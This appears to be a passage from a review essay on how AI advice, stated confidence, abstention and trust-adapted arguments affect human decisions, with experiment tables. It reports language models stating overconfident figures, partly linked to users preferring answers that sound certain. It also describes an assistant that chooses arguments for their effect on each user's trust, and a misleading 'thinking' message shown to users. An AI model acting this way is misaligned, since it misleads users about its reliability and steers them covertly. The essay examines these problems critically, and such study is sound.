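An AI can show what it concluded from each type of evidence instead of arguing for its answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person judged 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Some people also saw the model's separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Half the participants saw written explanations.

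| Display | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Split verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Split verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

People who saw the most information followed more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. From the top row to the bottom, d′ calculated from agreement rises only from 0.31 to 0.38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The criterion c moves much further, from −0.31 to −0.56. So people agreed with the AI more but were not noticeably better at telling when it was right.

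The bottom row combines two changes. On average across people with and without explanations, splitting the verdict raised the share of right advice people followed from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both differences were significant. Explanations had a similar effect on right advice, but their effect on wrong advice was small and could have been due to chance.

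Accuracy rose by five points between the top and bottom rows because the AI was right more often than the participants, who would have been even more accurate if they had simply copied it. The same changes in behaviour would have raised accuracy by less than one point if the AI had been right half the time, and lowered it by three points if the AI had been right 30% of the time.

Splitting the verdict in two made almost no difference to behaviour when the two verdicts conflicted. When they agreed, the share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. People seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Participants received no feedback, so they could not learn this. In a real system, agreement might indicate accuracy, and following it would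 then be reasonable. But two verdicts from the same model can share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent advisers.

### Stated confidence

A language model may have some internal indication of which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses "calibration gap" for the difference in reliability between the model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. Telling users how confident the model is could narrow this gap, but only if that confidence tracks the model's accuracy.

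Suppose three AIs are each right on 70 of 100 two-option cases, and a user is also right 70% of the time on every kind of case. The user follows an AI when it states at least 80% confidence and otherwise decides alone.

| | Surer half (50 cases) | Less sure half (50 cases) | User's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate confidence | States 90%, right on 45 | States 50%, right on 25 | 80% |
| Meaningless confidence | States 90%, right on 35 | States 50%, right on 35 | 70% |
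| Overconfidence | States 99%, right on 45 | States 85%, right on 25 | 70% |

With the first AI, the user gets 45 answers right by following it and 35 right alone. With the second, the stated confidence doesn't help the user decide when to follow it. The third AI's confidence figures are too high, but they are still higher for its better answers than for its worse ones. A user who learns that this AI is right only half the time when it states 85% can follow it only when it states 99%, and will then also score 80%.

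People can learn to make this kind of correction if they get feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a simulated AI's guesses about which colour of dot was most common, along with its confidence in each guess. The colours were equally common, so participants could judge each guess only by the stated confidence. The AI was right half the time. Participants said whether they thought each guess was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The table shows how often they judged correctly.

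| AI's stated confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly matched accuracy | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

Guidance that is right only half the time can still be useful if people can tell when it is right. Participants had the most trouble learning to interpret the AI's confidence when high confidence meant it was probably wrong, and 44% of that group never really learned the pattern. But the task was easier than most real ones. The AI's confidence was so informative that someone who used it perfectly could have correctly judged whether the AI was right or wrong on 97% of its guesses, and participants got feedback after every trial. They also had no judgement of their own to combine with the AI's.

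Language models' stated confidence is much less dependable. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model was given scenarios in which it should have been uncertain. It still expressed certainty in 14% of them when it stated its confidence in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence can be useful, but that rewording the request for it can change the figure enough to alter a decision based on a cut-off. Asking a model the same question several times is not a safe check either, because it may confidently repeat an error.

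Commercial pressure may make language models' overconfidence hard to fix. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites work by Zhou and colleagues that links it partly to training on human preferences, because users prefer answers that sound certain.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested how users respond to a real model's stated uncertainty. The 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that got four of them right. One group saw only the model's answers. The other groups also saw its uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning, or each word.

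None of the displays improved accuracy. People who saw no uncertainty got 65.7% right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%. The differences were not significant, though with 48 people in each group the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. Showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the model more often (73.0% versus 67.4%). Showing it for each reasoning step made them less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to open the model's links or search the web. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

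Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's overconfidence was one reason for the lack of benefit. They kept answers with poor uncertainty estimates to reflect how current systems behave. The experiment is therefore a realistic test of the displays, but it doesn't show what accurate estimates would achieve. The uncertainty in each display was also calculated differently, so differences between the groups may not come from the level of detail alone.

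Explaining why the AI is uncertain may add little. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but explaining its uncertainty did not change their confidence.

### Declining to advise

An AI that is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong could withhold advice instead of stating low confidence. The first AI in the worked example could withhold advice on the 50 cases where it was least confident. Its user could then follow all the advice it gave, decide those 50 cases alone and still score 80%, without interpreting any percentages. The overconfident AI would rarely withhold advice. If an AI's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the advice it withheld would be right as often as the advice it gave.

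The benefit also depends on whether people still accept the advice the AI does give. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, the selective AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people changed their answers to match it.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
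|---|---|---|
| Self-described experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among non-experts was not significant by itself, but the difference between experts and non-experts was. Declining to give advice seems to have kept experts receptive to it rather than made them more receptive. On questions they had first answered wrongly, experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the AI first declined, 57% with constant advice and 61% with selective advice. Afterwards, they accepted it 41% of the time with constant advice and 67% with selective advice.

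Experts who received selective advice found the tasks less demanding, as Wolczynski and colleagues' explanation requires. But the researchers estimate that the lighter load raised experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a 15-point difference.

Where the selective AI declined to give advice, the other AI recommended a different good option, even to people who had already chosen a good one. This needless disagreement also complicates the comparison, because it could have made experts less receptive to advice. Wolczynski and colleagues found that experts who met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, but they checked this only among experts who always received advice.

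An AI that admitted ignorance might also make it easier for users to do the same. Marcoccia and colleagues found that access to AI answers nearly stopped people saying "I don't know", but they did not test whether an AI's admissions of ignorance would have the opposite effect. Declining to answer also has a drawback. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns against filtering out low-confidence answers in a way that systematically suppresses information about underrepresented groups.

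### Arguments adapted to the user's trust

Of these designs, the one in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) is the closest to the question about attitudes. Its assistant argued against its own answer when the user's trust was high and in favour of it when trust was low.

Participants worked through 30 problems. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses. On each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In the main experiments, the AI was simulated and was right 71% of the time, or 64% in an overconfident version.

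The experiment recorded each trust rating before the next decision, which avoids a problem with the face and puzzle experiments, where participants gave their opinions of AI only at the end. When doctors' first diagnoses differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The model of weight and evidence predicts this pattern if trust increases the weight on all suggestions. But trust may not have been the cause, since doctors who were unsure of their own ability may have both trusted the AI more and followed it more.

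The adapted arguments reduced both kinds of error. When trust was above 8, the AI gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. When trust was below 5, it gave a short argument for its answer. The next table shows results from a follow-up experiment that replaced the simulated AI with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. The table covers science questions on which the person and the model initially disagreed.

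| | Same display for everyone | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In the main experiments, arguments against the AI's answer reduced over-reliance among trusting users. The sum of the two error rates also fell, so people were not just rejecting more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, as they would under procedure B in the earlier example. Showing the same arguments to everyone all the time helped less, and with the overconfident AI it made trusting users less accurate.

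These gains are less certain than they look. Each condition had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, and the largest effects come from decisions made when trust was very high or very low. The arguments could change a user's trust, and so affect which decisions counted as high-trust. For instance, if they moved the more sceptical users below the cut-off, the users left above it would no longer be comparable to the high-trust users in the other group. The results for all decisions avoid this problem and also mostly favoured the adapted arguments, but by a smaller margin.

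The method also requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from past interactions, such as how often the AI had recently been right, but their best estimate correlated at only about 0.5 with the trust users reported. Asking users about their general attitudes might not work either, because they cite earlier studies in which a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance. Someone who likes AI may still distrust a particular assistant that has just made two mistakes.

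High trust in an AI can be justified, as Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge. If an AI is right 90% of the time and its user 67% of the time, the user has good reason to trust it, and most arguments against its answers would be arguments against correct answers. An assistant should therefore respond to the difference between the user's trust and its own accuracy, which requires measuring both well.

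A more basic objection is that such an assistant manages people without their knowledge. It chooses arguments for their effect on the user, so two people with the same question hear opposite cases and may not realise why. Srinivasan and Thomason reject using the method to manipulate people or misrepresent the AI's beliefs, and they recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. Yet in one of their experiments, they showed distrustful users a message that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not help, but a forced ten-second pause for trusting users reduced over-reliance without deception.

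Srinivasan and Thomason did not compare people who knew about the adaptation with people who did not, so the method might work less well once users understand it. Giving everyone the best argument on each side would be more open, since it would hide nothing and require no estimate of trust, but their experiments did not include this option.

### Questions instead of answers

An AI can also leave the decision to the user and ask questions that help them make it. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes such an assistant for students discussing climate change. It asked for evidence, raised counter-arguments and had students compare options against stated criteria, but refused to choose. This avoids over-reliance on a suggested answer, although the questions could still steer students toward one. The students also had a briefing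 on how to check the AI's claims. Unless the other groups in the experiment had the same briefing, any advantage could come from the briefing rather than the questions.

The case for asking questions is stronger if giving answers weakens people's judgement after the AI is gone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment on this with 354 people. One group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, while the other worked alone. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" to get one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used the AI did worse on these and were less persistent.

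This AI was always right, so the harm did not come from following bad advice. People may have missed out on practice or lost the will to continue once the help disappeared. The second explanation would be less worrying for someone who always has access to AI.

Even successful help from an AI may not teach people to judge for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in the misinformation they discussed, but did not give them a lasting ability to recognise new misinformation alone. Researchers could test whether asking questions works better by having an AI give answers to one group and ask questions of another, then having both groups judge new cases without the AI.
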